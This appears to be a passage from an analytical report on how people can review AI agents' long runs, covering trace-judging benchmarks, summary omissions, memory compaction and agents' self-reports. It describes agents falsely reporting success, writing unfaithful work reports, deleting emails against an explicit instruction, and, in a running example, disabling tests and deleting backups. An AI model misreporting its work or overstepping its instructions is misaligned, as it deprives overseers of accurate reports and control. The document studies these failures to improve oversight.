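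This is not a direct test of DeepLog, because the neural network was small and learned from examples labelled normal or anomalous, whereas DeepLog learns only from normal operation. The HDFS scores varied widely between repetitions because each one held out different patterns. But 98% of the HDFS jobs have the same sequence of templates as some other job, so DeepLog's small training sample could have covered most of what it was later tested on.

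A one-off migration is closer to another of Xiao and colleagues' tests, in which a program learned from one system's labelled log and then ranked events in the other's. Someone who read the top 5% of the ranking would have found, on average, 16% of the anomalies in Blue Gene/L and 22% in HDFS, three or four times as many as by reading at random. But the program had seen the second system's templates in advance, without labels. When it hadn't, the figure for Blue Gene/L fell to 11%.

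In the overnight run, 5% is 30 actions, and the owner could spend a minute on each. If a detector did as well there, and the owner recognised 90% of the errors they reached, the chance of catching a given error would be 14% to 20%. Random reading gave 9%, and the filter assumed earlier, with a recall of 0.5, gave 45%. Anyone relying on the 45% should first check that their own filter's recall is about 0.5.

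### More alerts than people can answer

Industrial control rooms have had too many alarms for decades. In 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, rates a long-run average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 uses a similar target of about 150 alarms a day.

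Computer security teams receive alerts at a far higher rate than that. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They also cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, though alerts are unlikely to be the only cause. If a team of ten received 3,000 alerts in an eight-hour shift, each analyst would get one every 96 seconds, about six times the acceptable rate given in the guide. The comparison is rough, because a refinery alarm may need action within minutes, while a security alert may need a longer investigation.

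These limits are per person, but the shop's report has a limit of 20 flags per run. If the shop had ten agents working every night, the owner would get 200 flags a night, which would take five hours to read at 90 seconds each. The shop would need to set a single limit across all ten reports and keep only the flags with the highest scores.

Srikumar and Nguyen propose monitoring agents according to risk, so that one checking loan applications gets more attention than one summarising meeting notes. They also describe how Anthropic ran a light check on all of a model's traffic and saved the more intensive analysis for the small share that looked risky, which cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. As with the shop's filter, anything the light check misses gets no further look.

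Their other example is network monitoring, where teams may record only one packet in every 1,000. This works for spotting a flood of traffic, but action 431 was a single request and would have had a 0.1% chance of being in the log. It is better for the shop to record every action and for the owner to sample from the full log when choosing what to read.

### TRAIL: finding errors in agents' runs

Errors are much more common in agents' logs than in server logs. About 3% of the HDFS jobs were anomalous. TRAIL contains 148 agent runs, divided into 1,987 spans that each record one step, such as a call to a model or a tool. People found at least one error in 575 of the spans, or 29%. Looking for unusual events doesn't work well when errors are this common, so researchers instead use a language model as a judge to read the run and report where it went wrong.

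The runs in TRAIL come from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software. Four annotators marked 841 errors and recorded the span, impact and type of each, choosing from more than 20 types. A judge's answer is fully correct only if it names the right span and the right type. When TRAIL was released in May 2025, the best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench, or 11% overall. Three of the eight could not process the SWE-bench runs because the logs were too long.

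Two later systems break the job into parts. *AgentCompass* (2025) uses several stages. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5.4 judge each span separately and also run checks on the agent's work as a whole. For comparison, they also gave GPT-5.4 the whole run at once.

| Judge | Right span, GAIA | Right span, SWE-bench | Right span and type, GAIA | Right span and type, SWE-bench |
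|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole run | 55% | 24% | 18% | 5% |
| AgentCompass | 66% | 25% | 24% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4, whole run | 29% | 7% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82% | 86% | 62% | 64% |

The large gain came from changing the method, not the model. But Madvil and colleagues define accuracy here as the share of a judge's reported errors that match a marked error. This is a kind of precision, so missed errors don't lower it. Runs average 5.7 errors, so a judge that correctly reported one error per run would score 100% while missing more than 80% of the errors. Picking spans at random would score about 39% on GAIA and 19% on SWE-bench. GPT-5.4 scored lower than that when given whole runs, perhaps partly because a judge has to copy each span's long identifier correctly.

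Madvil and colleagues also work for Deepchecks, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they tested their own system. They used another language model to translate its findings into TRAIL's error types. An example in their paper shows why a reviewer should be careful with a judge's explanations. An agent failed to find two airflow figures it needed from a YouTube video and made them up. The judge gave the final step 2 out of 5, but wrote in its explanation that the answer correctly represented the values.

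The human labels have problems too. Madvil and colleagues found that annotators marked the same mistake on the model's call in some steps and on the tool's call in others. An annotator spent about 40 minutes on each SWE-bench run, but the log files for those runs average about 617,000 tokens, or roughly 31 hours of reading. Much of that is formatting and repeated text, but the annotators must still have skimmed a good deal. Reviewers checked the labels afterwards, but some errors are probably still unmarked.

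Any report built on such judgements also needs a sensible way to combine them into a verdict on the whole run. By default, Madvil and colleagues' system fails a run if any step in it fails. People found errors in 144 of TRAIL's 148 runs, so under this rule even a perfect judge would fail almost every run. Madvil and colleagues accept that the rule is too strict, since a minor formatting error that doesn't affect the result shouldn't count against a run.

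### TrajErrBench: the step that made a run fail

A reviewer usually cares more about the errors that mattered than about all the errors. In *TrajDebug*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, of which 50 (one per run) caused the failures. The agent later repaired 62% of the other 331. Another 7% remained but did no harm, for example when an agent miscounted some search results and never used the count.

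The TrajErrBench test set contains 486 failed runs, made up of 400 customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps and 86 programming tasks averaging 120. An error is decisive if correcting that one step, and letting the rest of the run go correctly from there, would have turned failure into success. A judge scores only by naming the exact step of the earliest decisive error, so naming an adjacent step counts as a miss.

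TrajDebug, their own system, keeps the step under inspection in full, summarises the two before it and reduces all earlier steps to an outline. To report an error, it must quote the faulty statement and whatever that statement contradicts, such as an instruction or a tool's result. It then discards errors that the agent repaired easily or that had no lasting effect, and chooses from the rest. It found the decisive step in 53% of the customer-service runs and 24% of the programming runs. When Qi and colleagues replaced the layered history with text cut to length, the figures fell to 20% and 15%.

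Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only a direct question about the whole run, also found 53% in customer service, one run fewer than TrajDebug out of 400. In programming it found 17%, or 15 runs compared with TrajDebug's 21. TrajDebug used a weaker model, which found 43% and 17% by itself, so the method clearly helped, but its advantage over the best direct prompt is small.

*TrajAudit* (2026) and *CodeTracer* (2026) deal with coding agents, and *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) deals with agents that research questions.

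| Study | What counts as a located error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Exactly the earliest decisive step | 53% customer service, 24% programming |
| *TrajAudit* | Exactly the faulty step, or any step within three of it | 40–56% exact, 62–71% within three |
| *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* | The earliest error in the run | 16% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *CodeTracer* | All faulty steps, with misses and false alarms both lowering the score (F1) | 46–48% |

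The percentages aren't comparable, but the looser target in *TrajAudit*, locating a fault to within three steps, may be the most useful for a person. The owner then has at most seven actions to read, which takes about ten minutes at 90 seconds each. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro located the most faults, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained them correctly more often.

Some scores also look better than they are because errors cluster in predictable places. In the runs of AI research assistants collected for *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), 68% of first errors were in the first step, so a program that always guessed that step would score 68% without reading the runs. Guessing is less accurate on TRAIL, but *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that it still beat GPT-4o, an older model, used as a judge. GPT-4o never named the exact step in 143 TRAIL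 runs, while always guessing the middle step was right in 10% of the GAIA runs and 3% of the SWE-bench runs.

Newer models will probably improve on these results. A bigger problem for the shop is that TrajErrBench contains only failed runs, and its judges know in advance that something went wrong. But the shop's migration finished, so the owner has to work out whether anything went wrong at all. Deleting the old backups could not count as a decisive error under Qi and colleagues' definition, because the migration would have succeeded either way.

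## What language models leave out when they summarize long logs

Now that the overnight migration has finished, the shop's owner mainly needs an account of what the agent did, and the easiest way to get one is to have a language model summarize the log. The summary usually reads well, and most of what it states is true. Its faults are mostly omissions, which the owner can't spot by reading it.

### Summaries of summaries

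Every language model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once. If a log is longer than that, software can cut it into pieces, have the model summarize each piece, and then have it summarize the summaries. Suppose the log of the shop's 600 actions averages 1,000 tokens per action, or about 450,000 words in total. The software might cut the log into six pieces of 100 actions and ask for a 300-word summary of each. A second pass reduces those 1,800 words to 300, and a third reduces the 300 to the three sentences at the top of the owner's report.

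*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic uses summaries to look for misuse of a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A single interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The first pass reduces it to a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the types of use and any possible harm, citing representative interactions that a person can open.

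A second pass over the summaries can reveal patterns that no single piece of the log contains. One request to click a button on a website could be an ordinary test, but a long series of them could come from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A second pass could also reveal that an agent had sent out customer records in 100 small batches, but only if the first-pass summaries mentioned the batches.

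Staff at Anthropic compared a sample of first-pass summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge whether there was harm, though summaries with minor gaps could still pass. At a 2% failure rate, about four in 200 summaries would have a serious omission. If the rate were the same for the shop's log, there would be an 11% chance of a serious omission in the summary of at least one of its six pieces.

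Sumers and colleagues found the second-pass reports harder to check because they contain broader inferences. A reviewer read the report first and, if it seemed to indicate misuse, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. This would catch a report that wrongly accused a user but would do little to catch one that left out misuse.

### How the losses multiply

If a log is summarized in three successive passes and each pass keeps 90% of the important items that reach it, the final summary contains 73% of the log's important items (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each pass keeps 80%, the final summary contains 51%.

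| Share kept by each pass | Share left after three passes | Of the four key actions, average number left | Chance that all four are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94% | 3.8 | 78% |
| 90% | 73% | 2.9 | 28% |
| 80% | 51% | 2.0 | 7% |

The last column assumes that the model keeps or drops each action independently. For the top layer to retain 90% of the important items, each pass would have to keep about 96.5% of those it receives.

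The passes probably don't drop equal shares of the items. In the example, the first pass shortens the text by a factor of 250 and the other two by a factor of six each, so the first probably causes most of the loss, and the later passes can't recover what it drops. The later passes might lose less than the table assumes, because the model is more likely to include an item that it has already included once.

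That also means the losses are systematic, so the model might omit the same kind of action from the report every night.

Splitting the log into pieces also separates related actions. If each piece covers 100 actions, the deletion of the old backups (action 305) and the end of the copying (action 420) fall into different summaries. A reader would learn that the agent deleted the backups too early only if both summaries mentioned the timing.

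### The middle of the log and the end of the summary

Position bias is a model's tendency to perform differently depending on where information appears in its input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, trace much of the interest in it to *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper in which Nelson Liu and colleagues had models answer questions from a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last. Putting it in the middle could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

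Long legal cases are closer to an agent's log, because only a small part of the text matters and a summarizer has to find that part. In the 1,049 cases used in *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025), sentences that stated a legal issue, a reason or a conclusion made up less than 8% of the text but about two thirds of the human-written summaries. Eight small, freely available models summarized the cases at the same length as the human summaries, and an AI judge checked which of the important facts each summary included. The best model scored 0.73 for coverage, and the human summaries scored 0.98.

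Depending on the model, the summaries left out 28% to 47% of the important facts and misstated 3% to 6%, which is roughly eight to eleven omissions for every misstatement. A reviewer who checks each sentence of such a summary against the log would therefore miss most of its flaws.

Unlike the human summaries, the models' summaries also drew mostly on the beginning and end of each case. Coverage was lower when the important sentences came later, but the relationship was weak (a correlation between −0.14 and −0.21). In 40 scientific articles, where about three quarters of the text belonged to the argument, position had little effect and the best models nearly matched the human summaries. Position bias seems to do the most harm when important material is rare. In an agent log where 4 of 600 actions are consequential, the share is 0.7%, less than a tenth of that in the legal cases.

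In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided summaries into five equal parts and measured how well the source supported the statements in each. When Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, wrote long summaries of texts of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Two of the other three models declined similarly, but Mistral did not. Scores for human summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline is not a feature of summaries in general.

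One possible cause is that as a summary gets longer, the model pays more attention to its own earlier sentences and less to the source. Yang and colleagues found this shift in Llama but not in Mistral, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Log summaries usually follow the order of events, so the least reliable sentences would describe the end of the run. Action 588, which shortened the data-retention setting, was 12 actions from the end.

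All of these results come from small or older models. Li and colleagues tested newer and much larger ones, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, on multiple-choice questions and on questions whose answer was in one of 20 documents. In the document task in English, the four largest models' scores differed by only two to three points between the best and worst positions for the answer. Two DeepSeek models performed almost equally well at every position when allowed to reason at length before answering, and Li and colleagues describe such "thinking" models as nearly immune to position bias.

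Both tasks are quite different from summarizing a log, because the model has to find one correct answer to a question and so knows what to look for. Without a question to guide it, a summarizer has to decide which facts deserve space, and it may find many relevant ones or none. The study is good evidence that a strong model can now find a fact in the middle of a long text when asked for it. It doesn't test whether the model would mention that fact unprompted, as the shop's owner needs it to.

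### A good story and an expensive mistake

Even a model with no position bias could leave out action 431 by giving it low salience, meaning low priority relative to other facts. A summary tends to give priority to what the text is mainly about, and probably also to what is repeated or sounds dramatic, but a reviewer needs to see the actions that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

Elaraby and Litman found evidence of such a preference. Their models covered the conclusions of legal cases, which give the outcome, better than the issues or reasons, even among passages of similar length and position. They also cite Trienes and colleagues, who found only weak agreement between the information models prioritize and the information people consider important.

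The table ranks the overnight run's four key actions by the expected loss calculated earlier and by how likely a summary is to mention them. For comparison, it includes an invented fault in the copying stage that took the agent 30 actions to fix. The rankings by likelihood of mention are guesses.

| Action | Position in the log | Place in the story | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fault, fixed after 30 actions | Middle | High: repeated setbacks, then success | Close to zero |
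| 212, disables 12 tests | 35% of the way through | Medium: part of getting the tests to pass | $1,000 |
| 431, sends customer records out | 72% | Low: one detail of a routine address check | $15,000 |
| 588, shortens data retention | 98% | Low: one of many settings | $2,000 |
| 305, deletes old backups | 51% | Low: tidying up, unrelated to the copying | $2,000 |

The summary would probably give the copying fault its own sentence, although the fault no longer matters. Of the four key actions, the one most likely to appear in the summary has the smallest expected loss. Action 305 is the worst placed, since it is in the middle of the log and outside the main story. The model might give the deletion some attention, but only if the command's wording makes it obvious.

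The agent's running commentary adds to the problem, because the summarizer reads it and it describes the run as the agent saw it. METR's analysis agents sometimes adopted the view of the agents they were studying.

A summary can also mention an action but make it sound harmless. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examines summaries of news interviews and product reviews written by four older models. In about 22% of cases, the summary's tone differed from the source's. For the interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, which happened in 9% to 13% of them. Describing action 431 as "Checked customer addresses with an outside service" would be a change of this kind.

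### When an agent summarizes its own memory

An agent's context window holds the instructions, the agent's messages and the results of its actions, so it fills up during a long run. When the window is nearly full, the software can replace the older contents with a summary and let the agent continue. Developers call this compaction.

An omission in an ordinary summary misleads its reader, but an omission during compaction can also change what the agent does next, because the agent then works from the summary. Suppose the shop's owner had told the agent to ask before deleting anything, and compaction had dropped that rule at action 300. The agent could then have deleted the backups at action 305 without any sign in its context that it needed permission. The scaffold can keep the full log separately, so compaction doesn't have to shorten it.

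In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can be connected to email and other services, to suggest which emails in an inbox she could archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer to shut it down. In her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she explained that the same workflow had gone well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction".

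The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Press accounts rely on Yue's posts and screenshots, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete the emails. Yue also told another user that she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed one but had not yet worked this out. A leftover instruction could have encouraged the agent to act without permission.

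The agent's account seems to contradict hers. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes its reply when she asked whether it remembered the rule: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just repeated the rule, so the agent could have given that answer even if compaction had removed the rule from its context. The reply is also a self-report, so it can't settle what was in the agent's context when the deletions began, though a saved copy of the compaction summary might.

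Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, because those messages were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers said OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Yue's messages were longer, such as "Stop don't do anything". The agent may not have read them until it was too late, but nobody has established this.

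Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often compaction drops an instruction, so we can't tell from this case whether the problem is rare. The usual precaution is to keep lasting rules in a file that the agent rereads, not only in the conversation, as Yue's agent did with her rule after the incident. The software could also log each compaction with its summary, so that the owner's report could include a line such as "Memory compacted twice, at actions 190 and 300; the rule about deletions is missing from the second summary." A program could check for the rule's exact wording, though it would give a false alarm if the summary paraphrased the rule.

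### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported way to reduce false statements near the end of a summary is to summarize parts of the text separately and then merge the results. When Yang and colleagues did this with Llama, the gap in how well the source supported the last fifth of the summary and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0. Other methods narrowed it only to about 7, and one widened it to 15.8. But they measured whether the source supports what the summary states, so the scores don't count omissions, and each extra merge could drop an important item.

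Another option is to give each part of the source an equal share of the summary. Alessa and colleagues list this among the methods that stood out for reducing bias towards the start of a text. In the overnight run, it would guarantee some space for the middle of the log, but it would also give a part containing 100 harmless file reads as much space as the part containing the request that sent out customer records.

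Extracting the important passages before summarizing should limit the compounding, because a copied passage can go straight to the top layer, but models don't copy reliably. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer questions about long documents and support each answer with passages from the text. Only 11% of the passages GPT-4o mini extracted matched the source word for word, although 96% overlapped with it by at least half. Models without extra training also tended to overlook evidence in the middle of a document. Training on artificial examples raised the share of exact copies from 44% to 78% for one small model and from 5% to 82% for another, and the trained models took evidence from more places in the text.

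Copying entries exactly is easier with logs than with ordinary documents because every action has a number. The model only has to choose the numbers, and software can copy the entries. A filter could replace the model in choosing the numbers. With 90% recall, it would pass an average of 3.6 of the four key actions directly to the top-level summary, along with about 30 harmless ones. Three summarization passes that each keep 90% of the key actions would leave an average of 2.9.

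Changing the order of the input has a smaller effect. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one supportive, one neutral and one opposed), with each set in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but order explained only 4% to 7% of the variation on that measure and made no reliable difference on the other two. The shop could put high-scoring actions at the start of the input, but the software would have to keep the action numbers because the order of events in a log carries information.

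Asking specific questions, such as "Which actions sent data outside the shop's systems, and what did they send?", looks more promising than asking for a summary. The model then has to search the log, which is closer to the task that Li and colleagues tested and found large models do well. The software should ask each question about each piece of the original log, because the summaries may have left out the answer. Five questions about six pieces would take 30 requests to a model, which would cost little compared with half an hour of the owner's time. However, exactly one document in the tests contained the answer, whereas a piece of a log might contain several relevant actions or none.

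With specific questions, the summarizer also looks only for what someone thought to ask about, so the software should add an open-ended question. Anthropic gave its summarizer a list of harms and told it to flag any other overtly harmful use. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not specifically cover. This is one success, and Sumers and colleagues don't report how often the open-ended instruction missed something.

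Nobody seems to have tested whether checking a summary's numbers in code catches important omissions. Code counts reliably, though, and this works well together with questions to the model. The log contains 10 network requests, so if the model lists only nine, the software can ask again about the missing one. A complete list could still misdescribe action 431 as an address check. To prevent that, the software could copy the destination and first few lines of data from the log and print them beside each request.

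## Reports that agents write about their own work

The owner also has the agent's self-report, "Migration complete, all tests pass." This report comes from the system under review, while a second model that summarizes the log at least works from a record that the agent did not write.

In a self-report, the model that did the work also chooses which facts to include, words them and judges whether the work succeeded. If it misread a test result at action 300, the report will probably repeat the mistake. Most instruments for supervising machines keep the work separate from the reporting. For example, an engineer decides what a fuel gauge shows and a float in the tank moves the needle, so the engine does not control the reading.

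### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the work these reports cover. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to record while working with coding agents on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 actions from 205 code repositories. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions.

A session can leave three records: the agent's stated plan, the log, and the self-report, which the researchers took to be the agent's last message. They used a language model to extract the planned steps and the claims, sorted both into the same six types as the actions (reading, writing, executing and so on), and then calculated three measures.

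- Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Each claim can match at most one action.
- Recoverability shows how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report. A model sees only the report and lists the types of action it implies, and the score is the F1 between that list and the log's count of each type.
- Repair is the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appear in the same order in the log. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the work.

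Mean omission was 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. Mean recoverability was 0.202.

These figures mostly reflect how short the reports are compared with the logs. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. If each claim matched a different action, omission would still be 55/59, or 0.932. The actual median was 0.949, which corresponds to matching three actions. Length also limits recoverability. A model that listed four actions, all of the right types, would score only 0.127 on a log of 59. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that omission is inevitable, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

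Omission also gives a file read the same weight as a deletion. The shop's self-report contains two claims, so its omission is at least 598/600, or 0.997. A report that described only the four consequential actions would score 0.993. The scores are almost identical, although the first report has a completeness of zero and the second 100%.

A developer may also make several requests in one session. The agent's last message may cover only the last request, while the log covers all of them, so the study probably overstates how much agents leave unreported.

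Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. A thin report is therefore normal and is almost no indication that the work will need correcting.

### Drifting back to the plan

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

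Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was zero, so reports were not generally skewed towards the plan. But repair rose as the agent's actions departed further from the plan (correlation 0.55). Where they departed furthest, the reports resembled the abandoned plan more than the work done.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and repair can't be above zero. The more planned steps are missing from the log, the higher repair can be. Some correlation would therefore appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked that the result did not depend on the lengths of the three sequences, but this doesn't remove the effect. They also caution that the result shows neither intent nor false claims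 about outcomes.

Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps, and how far they departed from their plans did not predict whether developers later corrected the code. A departure is not a bad sign in itself, but it still gives a reviewer a reason to check that each reported step is in the log.

### Outcomes that nobody checked

Of the claims in the reports, 63% stated that the agent had done something, 32% stated an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", and 5% stated that the agent had not done something. Outcomes matter most to the reader and are the hardest to confirm, because a log records operations. Confirming an outcome takes a verifying action, such as running the tests after fixing the bug. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 99 claims with the logs by hand, including these five. (A pull request, or PR, is a proposal to merge changes into a project.)

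| Claim in the self-report | What the log contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Text searches through test files, but no test run | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no push | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Checks on an automated build, but no command that creates a pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Yes |
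| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posts a comment | Yes |

Other unsupported claims gave counts, such as "modified 39 files", that nothing in the log could confirm. An unsupported claim may still be true, for example if someone else created the pull request, and the agent may have believed what it wrote.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. The model's agreement with the hand coding had a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model rated 66 of the 99 claims as supported, compared with 36 in the hand coding. Of the 44 claims on which they disagreed, the model rated 37 as supported and the hand coding rated the other seven as supported. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. They trust the omission figure more, since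 a lenient judge could only make the reports look more complete than they were.

A team that uses a model to check its agent's reports could run into the same leniency. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) attributes this leniency to AI judges treating a confident closing message as evidence of success. The paper also used AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps whose outcomes can be checked against a database. Among agents that explicitly signalled when they were done, 76% of failures ended with a false claim of success.

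Agents that control robots have the same weakness. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three agent set-ups reported success after 120 of 126 successful attempts, but reported failure after only 40 of 99 failed ones. A report of failure was therefore right at least 87% of the time. A report of success may have been right as little as 67% of the time, depending on how many of the other 59 failed attempts ended without any claim.

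The agents often had the evidence they needed to see that they had failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, Claude Code ended 82% of its failed attempts by claiming completion, and Codex 71%. A fresh model that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Telling the agents which individual actions had failed made little difference, because every step can succeed while the task as a whole fails.

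### How often the reports are wrong

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.6% of them the agent had misreported its own progress, typically by claiming success too early. Most of the 16,118 episodes did no harm beyond extra effort for the developer and lost trust. But developers don't object to false reports they believe, so the method misses those reports.

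Misreporting made up a growing share of these episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became less frequent per message. A change in the mix of sessions could explain part of the rise. Misreporting was more common in command-line sessions (26.7%) than in code editors (20.4%), and most of the command-line sessions came late in the period. The share also rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

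Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat and compared the claims with the records, whether or not anyone had objected. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they showed, and 100 of those had two or more such claims.

They also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request was unchanged. In another, it reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check result was for the previous version. Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out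 such a problem.

This study, the one by Tang and colleagues and the one by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich all draw on SWE-chat, so they aren't independent evidence. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public projects, and rates at companies may differ.

Yang and colleagues had more success with automatic checking. Their detector gives OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a list of the ways claims go wrong and has it compare each claim with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When given a one-line request instead, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The researchers warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. The detector also can't find omissions, because it checks only what a report states.

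### What an agent can answer but doesn't report

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the missing information more directly. They ran agents on 37 programming tasks and had a model write questions about what happened in each run, including failures, risks and decisions. Another model then answered 4,799 questions using different parts of the record. It could use all of the agent's reports up to that point, so information reported before the last message also counted.

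| Source of the answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

The full record scores so high partly because the researchers dropped questions that couldn't be answered from it, though this changed the gap between the record and the reports by less than a percentage point. In 30 runs where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, the gap was still 35 points at the end of the run.

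In one run, the agent discovered that changing a password on some websites could cause a server error on the user's other devices, when it should only have logged the user out there. None of the agent's reports explained this. The agent could probably have described the risk if asked, but a supervisor would have had to suspect it first.

Human annotators found that 55% to 59% of the lost information concerned things the reports mentioned without enough detail. Adding another brief mention didn't help the reader answer questions, but adding the evidence raised the reader's score by 19 points. When a model rewrote the reports from the full record at the same length, the score rose by only about eight points. Better writing would therefore recover some of the missing information, but a short report still has to leave most of it out.

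### Training a model to confess

The training that makes agents useful may also encourage them to overstate success, because it rewards answers that look correct and complete, and admitting a shortcut can lower the reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After its main answer, the model writes a second message, the confession, which lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate scoring model rewards the confession for honesty alone. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting a shortcut there does not lower it.

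In one example, the task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the word counts were wrong. It then stated in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations left unconfessed is higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

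In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak scoring model that the main model could fool. The main model learned to exploit it in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate during training. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent story. It calls the work a limited-scale proof of concept.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) includes a test of whether models admit to traits nobody trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 31 of 160 questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5% of the questions about any one trait. None of these models had OpenAI's confession training. A false confession would still take up the owner's time, as a false alarm from a filter does.

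Other researchers have tried different ways to get honest accounts from models. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested several on models that lie. Prompts that encourage honesty and extra training on general examples that discourage deception worked best. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small add-on to report honestly and switches it off during ordinary work, so the training can't make the main model worse at its job, as OpenAI's method might.

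None of these results comes from a run of several hours. OpenAI's confession covers the model's last answer, but the shop would need one covering 600 actions, some of which may no longer be in the agent's context window. OpenAI also found that confessions missed most of these violations because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent that thought sending customer records to an address-checking company was a normal part of the job would have no reason to confess it.

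### Should the owner see the self-report first?

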